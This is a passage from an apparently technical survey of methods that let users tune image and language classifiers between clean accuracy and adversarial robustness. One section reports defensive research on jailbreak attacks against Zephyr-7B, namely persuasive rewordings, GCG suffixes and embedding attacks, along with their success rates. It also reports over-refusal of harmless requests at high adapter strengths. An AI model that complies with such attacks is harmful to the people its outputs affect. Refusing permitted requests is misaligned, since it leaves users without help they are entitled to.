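where h is the stack of channels. When Γ and B are zero, the channels stay as they are. In ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet34, these additions increase the parameters by 4.6% and the arithmetic by 0.09%. Hou and Liu describe no separate normalization layers for clean images.

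Hou and Liu also report one value of the scale Γ for each of 16 layers, and it falls in every layer as ε grows. The largest change is in the second layer, from 1.025 at ε = 0 to 0.989 at 8/255. They interpret this decline as a sign that TCN suppresses unstable features under stronger attacks. But a change of under 4% is small, and one number per layer cannot show which channels shrink. Most of the network's adjustment to ε may come from the shifts or from differences between individual channels.

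### Five budgets, weighted towards clean images

Training over several budgets predates TCN. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (2019) recommended it as a remedy for the "robustness cliff", a sharp drop in robustness when the attacker's budget is slightly larger than the one used in training. TCN adds the budget as an input, so the network can behave differently at each budget.

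Hou and Liu present TCN as covering a continuum of budgets, but in their image experiments they train it on five: 0, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. The probability of drawing 0 is

p = M / (M + N)

where N is the number of nonzero budgets, here 4, and M is a weight that the developer chooses. The nonzero budgets share the remaining probability equally. With M = 1, all five are equally likely. With M = 3, about 43% of the draws are clean and each nonzero budget gets about 14%.

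### A dedicated model for every budget

For comparison, Hou and Liu trained a dedicated model at each of the five budgets and tested every model at all five. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 under PGD-20. The last row shows TCN with its setting matched to each column's test budget.

| Model | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated, trained at 0 | 95.09% | 57.86% | 8.94% | 0.14% | 0.00% |
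| Dedicated, trained at 1/255 | 93.09% | 86.80% | 76.80% | 51.01% | 20.50% |
| Dedicated, trained at 2/255 | 91.11% | 85.81% | 79.28% | 61.39% | 28.68% |
| Dedicated, trained at 4/255 | 88.51% | 83.92% | 78.61% | 65.51% | 36.57% |
| Dedicated, trained at 8/255 | 84.07% | 80.27% | 75.82% | 65.71% | 43.10% |
| TCN, matched setting | 93.85% | 87.46% | 80.49% | 66.36% | 45.16% |

In nearly every column, the best dedicated model is the one trained at that budget, a pattern Hou and Liu call "diagonal dominance". They ran the same test on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and repeated all three tests with WideResNet-28-10, a much larger network. In total, the model trained at the column's budget is best in 24 of 30 columns.

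In the other six, the best model is always the one trained at the next larger budget, by margins of 0.2 to 1.6 points. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) found a similar effect in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. When they raised the training budget from 8/255 to 9.6/255 while still testing at 8/255, robust accuracy rose from 50.80% to 51.81%. Training at the expected attack budget is therefore a good rule, but training at a slightly larger one sometimes works better.

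Neighbouring models often differ only slightly. On CIFAR-10, the model trained at 4/255 is within 0.7 points of the best dedicated result at both 2/255 and 4/255. The gaps are larger at the ends of the range. Its clean accuracy is 6.6 points lower than the ordinary network's, and its robust accuracy at 8/255 is 6.5 points lower than that of the model trained at 8/255.

### TCN against the matched models

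On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, TCN beats the matched dedicated model at all four nonzero budgets, by 0.7 to 2.1 points, but its clean accuracy is 1.2 points lower. With the larger network, it is better at three budgets and slightly worse at the other two. At least under this attack, one network with 4.6% more parameters can replace five dedicated models.

TCN compares less favourably on the other image sets. Over all 30 comparisons, it beats the matched model 12 times and trails it by more than a point 13 times. Its clean accuracy is lower in all six experiments, by 0.8 to 5.4 points. On Tiny-ImageNet with ResNet-18, it trails the matched model at every budget.

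The worst case is Tiny-ImageNet with WideResNet-28-10, where TCN has 21.82% robust accuracy at 8/255 and the matched model has 39.61%. TCN set to 8/255 resists this attack better than a dedicated model trained at 2/255 (15.27%) but worse than one trained at 4/255 (33.59%). The smaller ResNet-18 version of TCN reached 34.01%, so the cause isn't simply a lack of capacity. Perhaps the setting changed the larger network's clean behaviour too little, since its clean accuracy at a setting of 0 was only 1.4 points below the matched model's. Hou and Liu do not discuss the gap.

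TCN's largest lead over a dedicated model also looks doubtful. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18 at 4/255, TCN scored 38.86%, 4.6 points above the dedicated model's 34.30%. But when Hou and Liu trained TCN on the same dataset and architecture with four different values of M, its scores at that budget were all between 34.19% and 34.48%.

According to the abstract, TCN "matches or surpasses a full ensemble of budget-specialized models" on all three image sets. If "ensemble" means choosing the right dedicated model for each budget, the claim is roughly true for CIFAR-10 under PGD-20 and false for Tiny-ImageNet. It could also mean the actual ensemble in the CIFAR-10 experiments, which has five times the parameters of one network. That ensemble is a weak baseline because it averaged 65.14% over the five budgets, less than the dedicated model trained at 8/255 alone.

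### What a user gets at one setting

The matched row in the table combines results from five settings, and no user has all five at once. The 93.85% in the first column and the 45.16% in the last come from different settings. The next table shows TCN's results on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 when the setting stays fixed and the attack changes.

| TCN's setting | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | Average |
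|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.85% | 86.60% | 74.50% | 44.93% | 11.68% | 62.31% |
| 1/255 | 92.86% | 87.46% | 79.48% | 58.06% | 22.16% | 68.00% |
| 8/255 | 87.44% | 83.73% | 79.58% | 69.80% | 45.16% | 73.14% |
| Matched to the attack | 93.85% | 87.46% | 80.49% | 66.36% | 45.16% | 74.66% |

With the budget set to 0, the network reaches 93.85% clean accuracy but only 11.68% robust accuracy against attacks of size 8/255. Raising the setting to 8/255 lowers clean accuracy by 6.4 points and increases robust accuracy by 33.5 points. A setting of 1/255 is a usable compromise, with clean accuracy 1 point lower than at 0 and robust accuracy 10.5 points higher. OAT offered no such compromise on this image set because its robust accuracy jumps suddenly just above λ = 0.

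With its setting fixed at 8/255, TCN has 3.4 points more clean accuracy and 2.1 points more robust accuracy than the dedicated model for that budget. Some of this gain comes from training on varied budgets, since a network trained over a uniform range of budgets, without the budget as an input, reached 87.59% clean accuracy. But that network had only 39.21% robust accuracy at 8/255, 6 points less than TCN at almost the same clean accuracy. This suggests that giving the network the budget as an input during training helps even users who never change the setting.

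Matching the setting to the attack can even lower robust accuracy. Against a 4/255 attack, the matched setting gives 66.36% robust accuracy, compared with 69.80% for the 8/255 setting. Averaged over the five budgets, perfect matching is only 1.5 points better than leaving the setting at 8/255.

That average also favours small budgets, because three of its five points lie at or below 2/255. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet et al., 2025) proposes "expected robustness", the average accuracy over all budgets from zero to a target. Joining TCN's five measured points with straight lines gives an expected robustness of about 68.3% for the fixed 8/255 setting and 68.1% for matched settings. If attacks of every strength up to 8/255 were equally common, adjusting the setting would gain the user almost nothing. Adjusting it helps mainly when most images are clean,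 or when attacks are known to be weak.

Perfect matching also assumes that the user knows the attacker's budget, and Hou and Liu leave the case of an unknown budget to future work.

Hou and Liu's test on unseen budgets is weaker evidence for a continuous control than its name suggests. They attacked the CIFAR-10 network with budgets missing from training, but each time gave the network the nearest larger setting that training had included. For attacks of 5/255, 6/255 and 7/255, this setting was 8/255, and robust accuracy was 64.04%, 57.63% and 51.35%. These values lie on a smooth line between the 69.80% and 45.16% that the same setting gives at 4/255 and 8/255. The dedicated model follows a similar line 3 to 4 points lower, although it was trained only at 8/255. Hou and Liu did not test a setting such as 3/255 or 6/255, which the sines and cosines are meant to handle.

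They also tried the method on a text classifier that sorts news articles by topic. The attacker replaces words with similar ones, and ε limits how different the replacements may be. TCN had the best accuracy at one of six limits. Its accuracy averaged 50.8% over the six, while a dedicated model trained at the loosest limit averaged 51.3% without any setting to adjust.

### Results under AutoAttack

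All the image results so far come from PGD-20. Hou and Liu also tested the CIFAR-10 networks with AutoAttack, again matching TCN's setting to the test budget.

| Test budget | ResNet-18: best dedicated model | ResNet-18: TCN | WideResNet-28-10: best dedicated model | WideResNet-28-10: TCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.09% | 93.85% | 95.37% | 94.56% |
| 1/255 | 83.65% | 84.25% | 85.66% | 86.36% |
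| 2/255 | 75.03% | 73.92% | 79.14% | 76.03% |
| 4/255 | 56.97% | 54.66% | 63.09% | 52.76% |
| 8/255 | 31.29% | 25.28% | 37.51% | 24.47% |

In Hou and Liu's own results, TCN leads only at 1/255. At 8/255 it trails by 6 points with the smaller network and by 13 with the larger one. These results contradict their claim that TCN matches or surpasses the best dedicated model at every budget, under every attack and with both networks.

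TCN also loses its advantage at a fixed setting. A ResNet-18 TCN set to 8/255 has 87.44% clean accuracy and 25.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The dedicated model trained at 4/255 is better on both, with 88.51% and 26.78%.

TCN's robust accuracy at 8/255 is 20 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-20 on one network, and 22 points lower on the other. A drop of about 4 points is typical for adversarial training. In *ExGrad* (2026), for example, two dedicated CIFAR-10 models dropped from 53.41% to 49.12% and from 55.21% to 51.84%. Gowal and colleagues treated a drop of about 10 points as an extreme case of gradient masking. TCN's drop is about twice that, so much of its apparent robustness to large attacks probably comes from gradients that make PGD less effective.

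### How strong the dedicated models were

The robust accuracy of Hou and Liu's own dedicated models also falls more than usual under AutoAttack, by 12 points with ResNet-18 and 8 with WideResNet-28-10. Their CIFAR-10 models were already weak, and the ResNet-18 trained at 8/255 has 31.29% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Ordinary adversarial training of the same network gave 46.74% in *Robust Alignment* (2026) and 48.51% in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020).

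Weight decay and the length of training could explain much of the difference. Weight decay is a penalty that keeps a network's weights small. Pang and colleagues found that a slightly different value can lower robust accuracy by more than 7 points, and their recommended value is 25 times the one Hou and Liu used. Hou and Liu trained for 200 passes through the data, cut the learning rate after 100 and 150, and do not mention early stopping. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) cut the learning rate at the same points in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training.

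TCN was trained under the same conditions as the dedicated models, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But a network trained on each image at several budgets may overfit less than one trained at a single budget. If so, stopping the dedicated models before they overfit would remove part of TCN's lead under PGD-20.

The Tiny-ImageNet figures are odd in the opposite direction. Hou and Liu's dedicated WideResNet-28-10 has 39.61% robust accuracy at 8/255, while *Robust Alignment* lists 23.97% under PGD-10 for the same architecture. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) lists 21.67% under PGD-20 for a close relative of ResNet-18, against Hou and Liu's 36.76% for ResNet-18. Hou and Liu report no AutoAttack results on Tiny-ImageNet, so it is unclear whether their models are unusually robust or their attack was unusually weak. TCN's 21.82% is about 18 points below the dedicated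 model in their experiment, but it is close to what other groups get from dedicated models.

### The weight on clean images

Developers using TCN still have to choose M before training, and that choice shifts the balance between clean and robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-28-10, raising M from 1 to 4 increased clean accuracy at a setting of 0 from 94.19% to 94.91%, but lowered robust accuracy at 8/255 with the matched setting from 48.27% to 43.71%. The loss of 4.6 points shows how much the extra training at 0 interferes with the 8/255 setting through the filters they share.

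The effect varies. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, M = 3 gave 1.8 points more clean accuracy and 1.7 points more robust accuracy than M = 1. On CIFAR-100, the same network gained 4.2 points of clean accuracy as M rose from 1 to 4, with no loss of robustness at 8/255.

Hou and Liu's main CIFAR-10 results are for M = 3 with ResNet-18 and M = 2 with WideResNet-28-10. They recommend a moderate weight but give no rule for finding it, so a developer with new data would have to train several networks and compare them.

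## Interpolating and scaling weights after training

With TCN and the methods before it, a developer has to choose the range of settings before training. Alternatively, they can train two related networks in the ordinary way and add the control afterwards by mixing their weights.

### Moving along a line between two networks

Let θ₀ be the weights of one network and θ₁ the weights of another with the same architecture. With Δ = θ₁ − θ₀, the mixed network has weights

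θ(s) = θ₀ + s · Δ

Setting s = 0 gives the first network, and s = 1 gives the second. If a weight is 0.20 in the first and 0.28 in the second, it is 0.24 at s = 0.5. Values of s below 0 or above 1 extrapolate, so the same weight is 0.32 at s = 1.5.

Changing the setting takes one multiplication and one addition per weight. The resulting network has no extra layers and runs as fast as either original. FLOAT also scales a change to the weights, but its change is random noise, whereas Δ comes from training.

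Setting s to 0 or 1 gives exactly one of the two original networks. Neither loses accuracy from sharing weights with the other, whereas OAT does at λ = 0. Values of s between 0 and 1 are riskier because they give weights that were never used in training.

For two networks trained separately, the middle usually fails. The order of the channels in a layer is arbitrary, so a filter that ends up in channel 1 of one network may end up in channel 2 of the other. Take a tiny network with two channels that computes

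a₁ · max(0, w₁x) + a₂ · max(0, w₂x)

With w = (1, −1) and a = (1, −1), the network outputs x for every input x. Swapping the channels gives w = (−1, 1) and a = (−1, 1), which doesn't change the output. But the two sets of weights average to zero, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input.

Fine-tuning both networks from a common start largely avoids this problem. Fine-tuning means training a finished network for a short time longer, often on a new objective. Most channels keep their original role, so each weight in one network corresponds to the same weight in the other. The weights also change little, and small weight changes alter a network's output roughly in proportion. Intermediate settings are therefore more likely to produce intermediate behaviour.

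Even then, the trade-off curve may be poor. In networks with batch normalization, the stored statistics also have to fit the mixed weights, so the safest approach is to recompute them for each setting on a sample of training images.

### Robust model soups

A "model soup" is a network whose weights are a weighted sum of several other networks' weights. The first soups combined networks fine-tuned for the same task with different training settings. *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts* (Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2023) instead combined networks trained against different attacks, and also included networks trained on clean images.

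Their attacks differ in how they measure the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm, used for the attack budgets in earlier sections, is the largest change to any one value. The ℓ₁ norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the ℓ₂ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the budgets were 8/255 for ℓ∞, 128/255 for ℓ₂ and 12 for ℓ₁. An ℓ₁ attacker can therefore push 12 of an image's 3,072 values from one extreme to the other, or change all of them by about 1/255.

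The procedure for CIFAR-10 was:

1. Train a WideResNet-28-10 from scratch against one type of attack, for 200 passes through the data.
2. Make a copy for each other type of attack, and fine-tune it against that attack for 10 passes.
3. Choose mixing weights that add up to 1, and compute the weighted sum of the networks.
4. Test the mixture, and repeat step 3 for a different balance.

The starting network has to be robust already because, according to Croce and colleagues, short fine-tuning doesn't work well from an ordinary classifier. Xie and Yuille saw the same asymmetry when they retrained only the normalization layers.

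A soup of two networks is a point on the line described above. Moving from the ℓ∞ network to its ℓ₁ version steadily lowered robust accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks and raised it against ℓ₁ attacks. For the more similar pairs, ℓ₂ with ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ with ℓ∞, some mixtures were more robust than either network alone.

In the experiment most relevant to users who want to trade robustness for clean accuracy, Croce and colleagues took an ImageNet vision transformer trained against ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 4/255 and fine-tuned a copy on clean images. Interpolating between the two models' weights gave a gradual trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. OAT's jump between λ = 0 and the next setting doesn't occur with this method, because the model doesn't switch between two sets of normalization layers.

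The fine-tuned end of the line can fall slightly short of the best clean accuracy. The robust transformer had 76.88% clean accuracy and an ordinary one had 82.64%, so fine-tuning has to recover almost six points. Croce and colleagues fine-tuned for a third of a pass, one pass and three passes through the data, and longer fine-tuning generally gave better soups. In a later experiment, they fine-tuned the clean copy for 100 passes to raise its clean accuracy slightly further.

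### Soups compared with joint training

Croce and colleagues also mixed three networks, one for each norm. Varying the mixing weights in steps of 0.2 gives 21 mixtures, each with a different balance between the norms. They tested these on 1,000 images using AutoPGD, the improved version of PGD used in AutoAttack, with 100 steps and five random restarts. This test is much harder than the PGD-7 attack used in most work on OAT and FLOAT, though it lacks AutoAttack's gradient-free search.

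They counted an image as robustly classified only if it survived all three attacks. The best soup, which combined only the ℓ∞ and ℓ₁ networks, reached 42.0%. A network trained jointly on all three attacks reached 47.2% using MAX, which trains on whichever attacked version of each image has the highest loss. With 1,000 test images, each figure has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the gap is probably real.

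MAX needed only slightly more compute than the soup overall. Croce and colleagues fine-tuned it from a robust network for 10 passes, as they did the ingredients of their soups. Because MAX needs three attacks per image, this comes to about 30 passes' worth of attacks, compared with 20 for the soup. Both are small next to the 200 passes that produced the starting network. Joint training is therefore the better choice for a developer who knows in advance that all three attacks matter equally.

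The soup is better for a developer who doesn't yet know the right balance. SAT, another joint method, picks one type of attack at random for each batch. Changing the probabilities would shift its balance, but would require training again. Croce and colleagues compared soups with MAX and SAT for two norms at a time. Both joint methods beat the soups for ℓ∞ with ℓ₁, and the results were similar for the other two pairs. How much performance is lost by choosing the balance after training therefore seems to depend on how different the two objectives are, and clean accuracy and robustness conflict quite strongly.

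Croce and colleagues show that mixing clean and robust networks gives smooth control over the balance between robustness and accuracy. They do not compare the mixtures with networks trained specifically for intermediate balances, so their results do not show how much accuracy the mixtures lose at those balances.

Soups need fewer training passes than dedicated models but more storage than OAT. Three CIFAR-10 networks take 220 passes, compared with 600 for three trained from scratch, and each further operating point requires only a test. But a device that needs to change its setting must store all three networks, or one network and two sets of weight differences, each as large as a network. If the setting never changes after installation, the developer can mix the weights once and ship a single network.

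### Going past the ends, and adapting to new images

The best mixing coefficient can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Croce and colleagues mixed the weights of an ℓ∞ network with those of its ℓ₂ version and measured robust accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks alone. On CIFAR-10, the best mixture was 90% ℓ∞ network and 10% ℓ₂ network. On ImageNet, the best coefficient was above 1 for the ℓ∞ network and negative for the ℓ₂ network, so the best result came from moving the weights away from the ℓ₂ version.

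The CIFAR-10 result may come mostly from weight averaging rather than from combining two kinds of robustness. Averaging weights from different points in one training run also tends to improve both clean and robust accuracy, and mixing a network with its own fine-tuned copy is similar. This doesn't explain the ImageNet result, where the best setting lies outside the segment between the networks and so isn't an average of them.

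Croce and colleagues also applied soups to images that differ from the training data but have not been attacked, such as blurred photographs, drawings and unusual views. They combined four vision transformers, one for each norm and one fine-tuned on clean images, and tried 460 sets of mixing weights between −0.4 and 1.4. They chose the best soup for each of eight image sets, usually using 1,000 labelled examples.

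| Method | Passes through a network per image | Average accuracy over eight image sets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 55.84% |
| Adversarial training (ℓ∞) | 1 | 56.09% |
| AdvProp | 1 | 60.14% |
| Averaging the outputs of the four networks | 4 | 60.02% |
| One soup for all image sets | 1 | 59.46% |
| A separate soup for each image set | 1 | 64.24% |

A single soup nearly matches an average of the four networks' outputs, using a quarter of the computation. The separate soups do best, but they use labelled examples from the images they will be applied to, unlike ordinary training and AdvProp.

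Their largest lead was on images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. The chosen soup reached 67.03% on these images, compared with 59.45% for the adversarially trained network. In this soup, the ordinary network had a weight of −0.4, the lowest they allowed, perhaps because a negative weight cancels some of that network's reliance on texture. They chose and tested the soup on the same 1,280 images, so its score is somewhat too high, but choosing among 460 candidates is unlikely to explain a lead of 7.6 points.

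A user may need little data to choose a setting. Croce and colleagues used 10 to 500 examples to choose soups, then tested them on other images. Accuracy was high and fairly stable when they used about 100 examples or more. However, these tests did not include an attacker, who can react to the user's choice.

### Scaling an adapter in a language model

Storing a second full-sized network is impractical for large language models, which have billions of weights. *Low-rank adapters* (LoRA) make Δ much smaller. An adapter leaves the original weight matrix W₀ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, A and B:

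W = W₀ + s · AB

For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, Δ would normally contain 16.8 million numbers. If A has eight columns and B has eight rows, together they contain only 65,536. The adapter strength s is normally 1 during training but can take any value afterwards.

*MIXAT* (2025) tests this control on Zephyr-7B, an open language model with seven billion weights. Unlike in image classification, the attacker rewords a harmful request or adds text to it so that the model answers instead of refusing. Researchers measure robustness by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the attack obtains a harmful answer, so lower is better. In place of clean accuracy, they measure utility, which covers how well the model answers ordinary questions and whether it answers harmless ones at all.

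The training method, MixAT, starts with persuasive rewordings of harmful requests in about half of the training batches and with the plain requests in the rest. It then runs a 10-step gradient attack on the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each piece of text inside the model. This attack resembles PGD on an image. An older method, CAT, uses the embedding attack without the rewordings.

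The loss has three terms. One lowers the probability of the harmful answer, another raises the probability of a fixed refusal, and the third keeps the model's answers to ordinary conversations close to those in a reference dataset. The third term has roughly the same role as the clean loss in OAT.

The next table shows the results without an adapter and with adapters at full strength.

| Measure | Strength 0 | MixAT, strength 1 | CAT, strength 1 |
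|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success: plain harmful requests | 85.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Attack success: persuasive rewordings | 87.5% | 0.0% | 25.0% |
| Attack success: added text found with gradients (GCG) | 85.0% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Requests on which at least one attack succeeds | 100.0% | 15.0% | 67.5% |
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) | 56.2% | 55.8% | 54.5% |
| Score for open-ended answers (MT-Bench) | 61.4% | 54.3% | 53.7% |
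| Harmless requests answered (XSTest) | 98.8% | 74.0% | 50.0% |

The attack figures come from 40 requests, so each request is worth 2.5 percentage points. In repeated runs on the MixAT model, at least one attack succeeded on between 12.5% and 17.5% of requests. Differences of a few points between settings therefore mean little.

The researchers then varied the strength from 0 to 1.5 in steps of 0.25. As the strength rose, the attack success rate fell, faster with MixAT than with CAT. Utility also declined gradually, but MixAT's was similar to or higher than CAT's at every strength. Between 0 and 1, utility changed little and rose slightly on some tests. The researchers consider 0.5 to 1.0 a good range for MixAT, where it keeps most of its robustness and loses little utility. Above 1, the model lost much more utility because it refused too many harmless requests.

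Over-refusal at scales above 1 makes sense because the correct response to every harmful request in the adapter's training was the same short refusal, so Δ largely encodes a tendency to refuse. Scaling Δ up strengthens that tendency without making the model better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

However, the model is already considerably less useful in the upper part of the recommended range. At a strength of 1, it refuses about a quarter of the 250 harmless questions in XSTest that sound dangerous, and its score for open-ended answers is seven points lower than without the adapter. Only the multiple-choice results stay nearly the same, so a developer who looked at those alone would set the strength too high.

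The right strength also differs between adapters. Three MixAT models trained with only the random seed changed answered 88.4%, 74.0% and 62.8% of XSTest questions at full strength, although attacks succeeded on the same share of requests in all three. A developer therefore has to test each new adapter instead of copying a recommended value.

The researchers also varied the share of batches that start from reworded requests, which has to be fixed before training. This share didn't work as a control. Across ten values from 0.1 to 1, the proportion of requests with at least one successful attack moved between 5.0% and 22.5% without a clear trend, and utility hardly changed. Adapter strength is easier to use because attack success falls steadily as the strength increases.

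Scaling one adapter may not find the best operating points. A newly trained adapter with a share of 1 answered 93.6% of the XSTest questions, and at least one attack succeeded on 12.5% of requests. Both results are better than the default adapter's at full strength, though plain harmful requests succeeded more often, at 7.5%. This was a single run, and XSTest results vary a lot between runs.

Scaling saves less here than it does for image classifiers, because testing takes longer than training. Training a MixAT adapter for Zephyr-7B took four hours on two graphics processors and cost about $11. The researchers report that running the GCG attack on 240 requests takes six days per model on one processor, or about a day for 40 requests. Testing seven strengths on 40 requests each would therefore take about a week, whether they came from one scaled adapter or seven separate ones. Scaling's advantage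 is that the operator can change the strength immediately, without loading another model.

### Curvature Tuning: changing the activation function

Hu, Gamba and Balestriero (2025), in *Curvature Tuning*, leave all the weights alone and change the activation function, the simple operation that a network applies to each number between layers. In many image classifiers this is ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and keeps positive ones. Curvature Tuning replaces it throughout the network with

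φ(x) = ½ · x · σ( kx / (1 − k) ) + ½ · (1 − k) · ln( 1 + exp( x / (1 − k) ) )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The user chooses one number k between 0 and 1 (Hu and colleagues call it β). As k approaches 1, the function becomes ReLU again.

Lower values of k round off ReLU's corner at zero. With k = 0.9, an input of 0 gives about 0.035 instead of 0, while an input of 1 still gives almost exactly 1. The formula averages two standard smooth functions because one tends to fall below ReLU and the other lies above it. Using only one would shift the average output of every layer, and the shifts would add up in a deep network.

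This method does not use adversarial training. The reason to expect any robustness comes from earlier work on curvature, which is how quickly a function's slope changes. *Robustness via Curvature Regularization and Vice Versa* (Moosavi Dezfooli, 2019) found a strong connection between the curvature of the loss around an image and robustness to adversarial examples. But that connection was found in networks whose weights had changed through training, so it does not show that smoothing the activation function of an unchanged network will make it robust.

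Hu and colleagues report average gains in robust accuracy of 1,032.64% for ResNet-50 and 1,494.46% for ResNet-152, against ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 8/255. These are relative gains over ordinary networks, and the underlying figures for ResNet-152 are much less dramatic:

| Image set | Ordinary network | With Curvature Tuning | Chosen k | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11.47% | 15.00% | 0.99 | 31% |
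| CIFAR-100 | 5.40% | 7.70% | 0.99 | 43% |
| ImageNet | 0.30% | 13.53% | 0.97 | 4,410% |

Nearly all of the headline relative gain comes from ImageNet, where robust accuracy started at only 0.30%. In absolute terms, robust accuracy rose by 3.5, 2.3 and 13.2 points. Against ℓ₂ attacks with a budget of 0.5, the same network gained 0.3 points on CIFAR-100 and nothing on the other two datasets. Even the best of these results is far below the roughly 50% robust accuracy that adversarial training gives a network of similar size on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

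The attack also seems to have been weak. Hu and colleagues used 1,000 images per test and say they followed the settings of RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests robust classifiers with AutoAttack. But their ordinary CIFAR-10 network kept 11.47% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 56.27% against the ℓ₂ attacks. In Hou and Liu's experiments, PGD-20 reduced an ordinary network to 0.00% at 8/255, and AutoAttack should be at least as strong. An attack that leaves an ordinary network with this much accuracy is not a reliable test of whether a small change has made the network more robust.

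Smoothing could also cause gradient masking. RobustBench invites attacks designed for a particular defence, especially where AutoAttack's own results suggest that it has overestimated robustness. The smoothed network has the same weights as the original, so one simple attack is to build adversarial images against the original ReLU network and try them on the smoothed one. If most of them still work, the gain is mainly due to a failure of the attack used to measure it.

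For each test, Hu and colleagues chose the k that gave the highest robust accuracy on that same test. Since k = 1 is the ordinary network, the reported result can never be worse than the starting point, and chance alone can produce small gains. They also don't report clean accuracy at the values of k chosen for robustness, so a user can't tell what both accuracies would be at those settings. Separate tests suggest that slight smoothing does little harm to clean accuracy. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the best k for clean accuracy was 0.94, which raised it from 69.76% to 69.84%, but the best k for robustness was 0.89.

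Curvature Tuning is the easiest control in this section to apply, because it changes one number and needs no training, but it has the weakest evidence. It might be more useful on a network that is already robust, where a small adjustment could shift the existing balance between robustness and accuracy.

### Using more computation instead

Some language models can become more robust without losing accuracy by spending more computation on each answer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), OpenAI researchers had two reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reason for longer before answering. Even without adversarial training for the tasks, many attacks succeeded less often as the models used more computation, with success rates falling towards zero, though there were important exceptions. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) found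 similar benefits in smaller open models when the attacker could not see the intermediate reasoning, but longer reasoning made the models less robust when the attacker could see it. An operator can also change the amount of reasoning after training, but more reasoning makes every answer slower and more expensive, whereas a scaled adapter takes the same time at any strength.

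## Mixing the outputs of an accurate and a robust classifier

A developer can take any accurate classifier and any robust one and average their outputs. Interpolating weights requires the two networks to share an architecture, and usually a starting point, but classifiers whose outputs are averaged can differ in size, design and training data. Each can therefore be the best available for its purpose. The drawback is that every image has to pass through both.

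### Averaging probabilities

Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, average the probabilities that the two networks give to each class. For class i, the mixture has

mᵢ = (1 − α) · pᵢ + α · qᵢ

where pᵢ comes from the accurate network and qᵢ from the robust one. Here α is the weight on the robust network, and the user can change it at any time.

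The mixture averages probabilities rather than logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities, because logits have no upper limit and an attacker can easily manipulate the accurate network. Suppose the robust network's weight, α, is 0.75, and it gives the correct class a logit of 4 and a wrong class 0, or about 98% and 2% as probabilities. An attack drives the accurate network's logits to 0 for the correct class and 20 for the wrong one. Averaging the logits gives 3 for the correct class and 5 for the wrong one, so the mixture chooses the wrong class. Averaging the probabilities gives about 74% and 26%, so the mixture still chooses the correct class. The accurate network can add at most 1 − α to the probability of a wrong class, however extreme its logits are.

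In a test with two ResNet-18 networks under PGD-10, averaging probabilities also gave a better trade-off curve. The last step is to take the logarithm of each mᵢ, because standard attacks are designed for logits, and gradient masking can weaken them when they are given probabilities.

### When the accurate network cannot overturn the robust one

Let y be the class that the robust network prefers and i any other class. In the mixture, the lead of y over i is

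m_y − mᵢ = (1 − α)(p_y − pᵢ) + α(q_y − qᵢ)

Nothing limits what an attack does to the accurate network, but its outputs are still probabilities, so p_y − pᵢ is at least −1. The lead is therefore at least α(q_y − qᵢ) − (1 − α), which is positive whenever

q_y − qᵢ > (1 − α)/α

The robust network's margin is the smallest value of q_y − qᵢ over all classes i other than y. If the margin exceeds (1 − α)/α for every image within the attack budget, the mixture predicts y for all of them. A large margin on the original image is not enough, because an attack may shrink it.

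At α = 0.75, the required margin is 0.25/0.75, or one third. If the robust network gives 70% to the correct class and 30% to another, and the accurate network gives 100% to that other class, the mixture still gives the correct class 52.5%. If the robust network's split is 65% to 35%, the margin is 0.30 and the correct class falls to 48.75%. At α = 0.5, the required margin is 1, which the robust network reaches only by giving the correct class 100%, and below 0.5 the required margin exceeds 1, so the condition can never hold.

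Mixing raises clean accuracy by the same arithmetic. Suppose the robust network misclassifies a clean image and the accurate network is certain of the correct class. The mixture at α = 0.75 corrects the mistake if the robust network's probability for the wrong class exceeds its probability for the correct class by less than 1/3. Mixing therefore works well if the robust network has large margins when it classifies attacked images correctly and small margins when it misclassifies clean ones.

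Bai and colleagues found this pattern in an adversarially trained ResNet-18. Its median margin was 0.933 on attacked images that it classified correctly and 0.378 on clean images that it misclassified. At α = 0.75, the mixed classifier should keep most of the ResNet-18's robustness, but it can correct fewer than half of the ResNet-18's mistakes on clean images.

On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under PGD-20 jumped from nearly zero to over 30% around α = 0.5, which is consistent with the condition. The higher figure is about two thirds of the robust accuracy of the robust network alone. The useful range of α therefore starts at about 0.5. Above that, robust accuracy kept rising while clean accuracy fell slowly.

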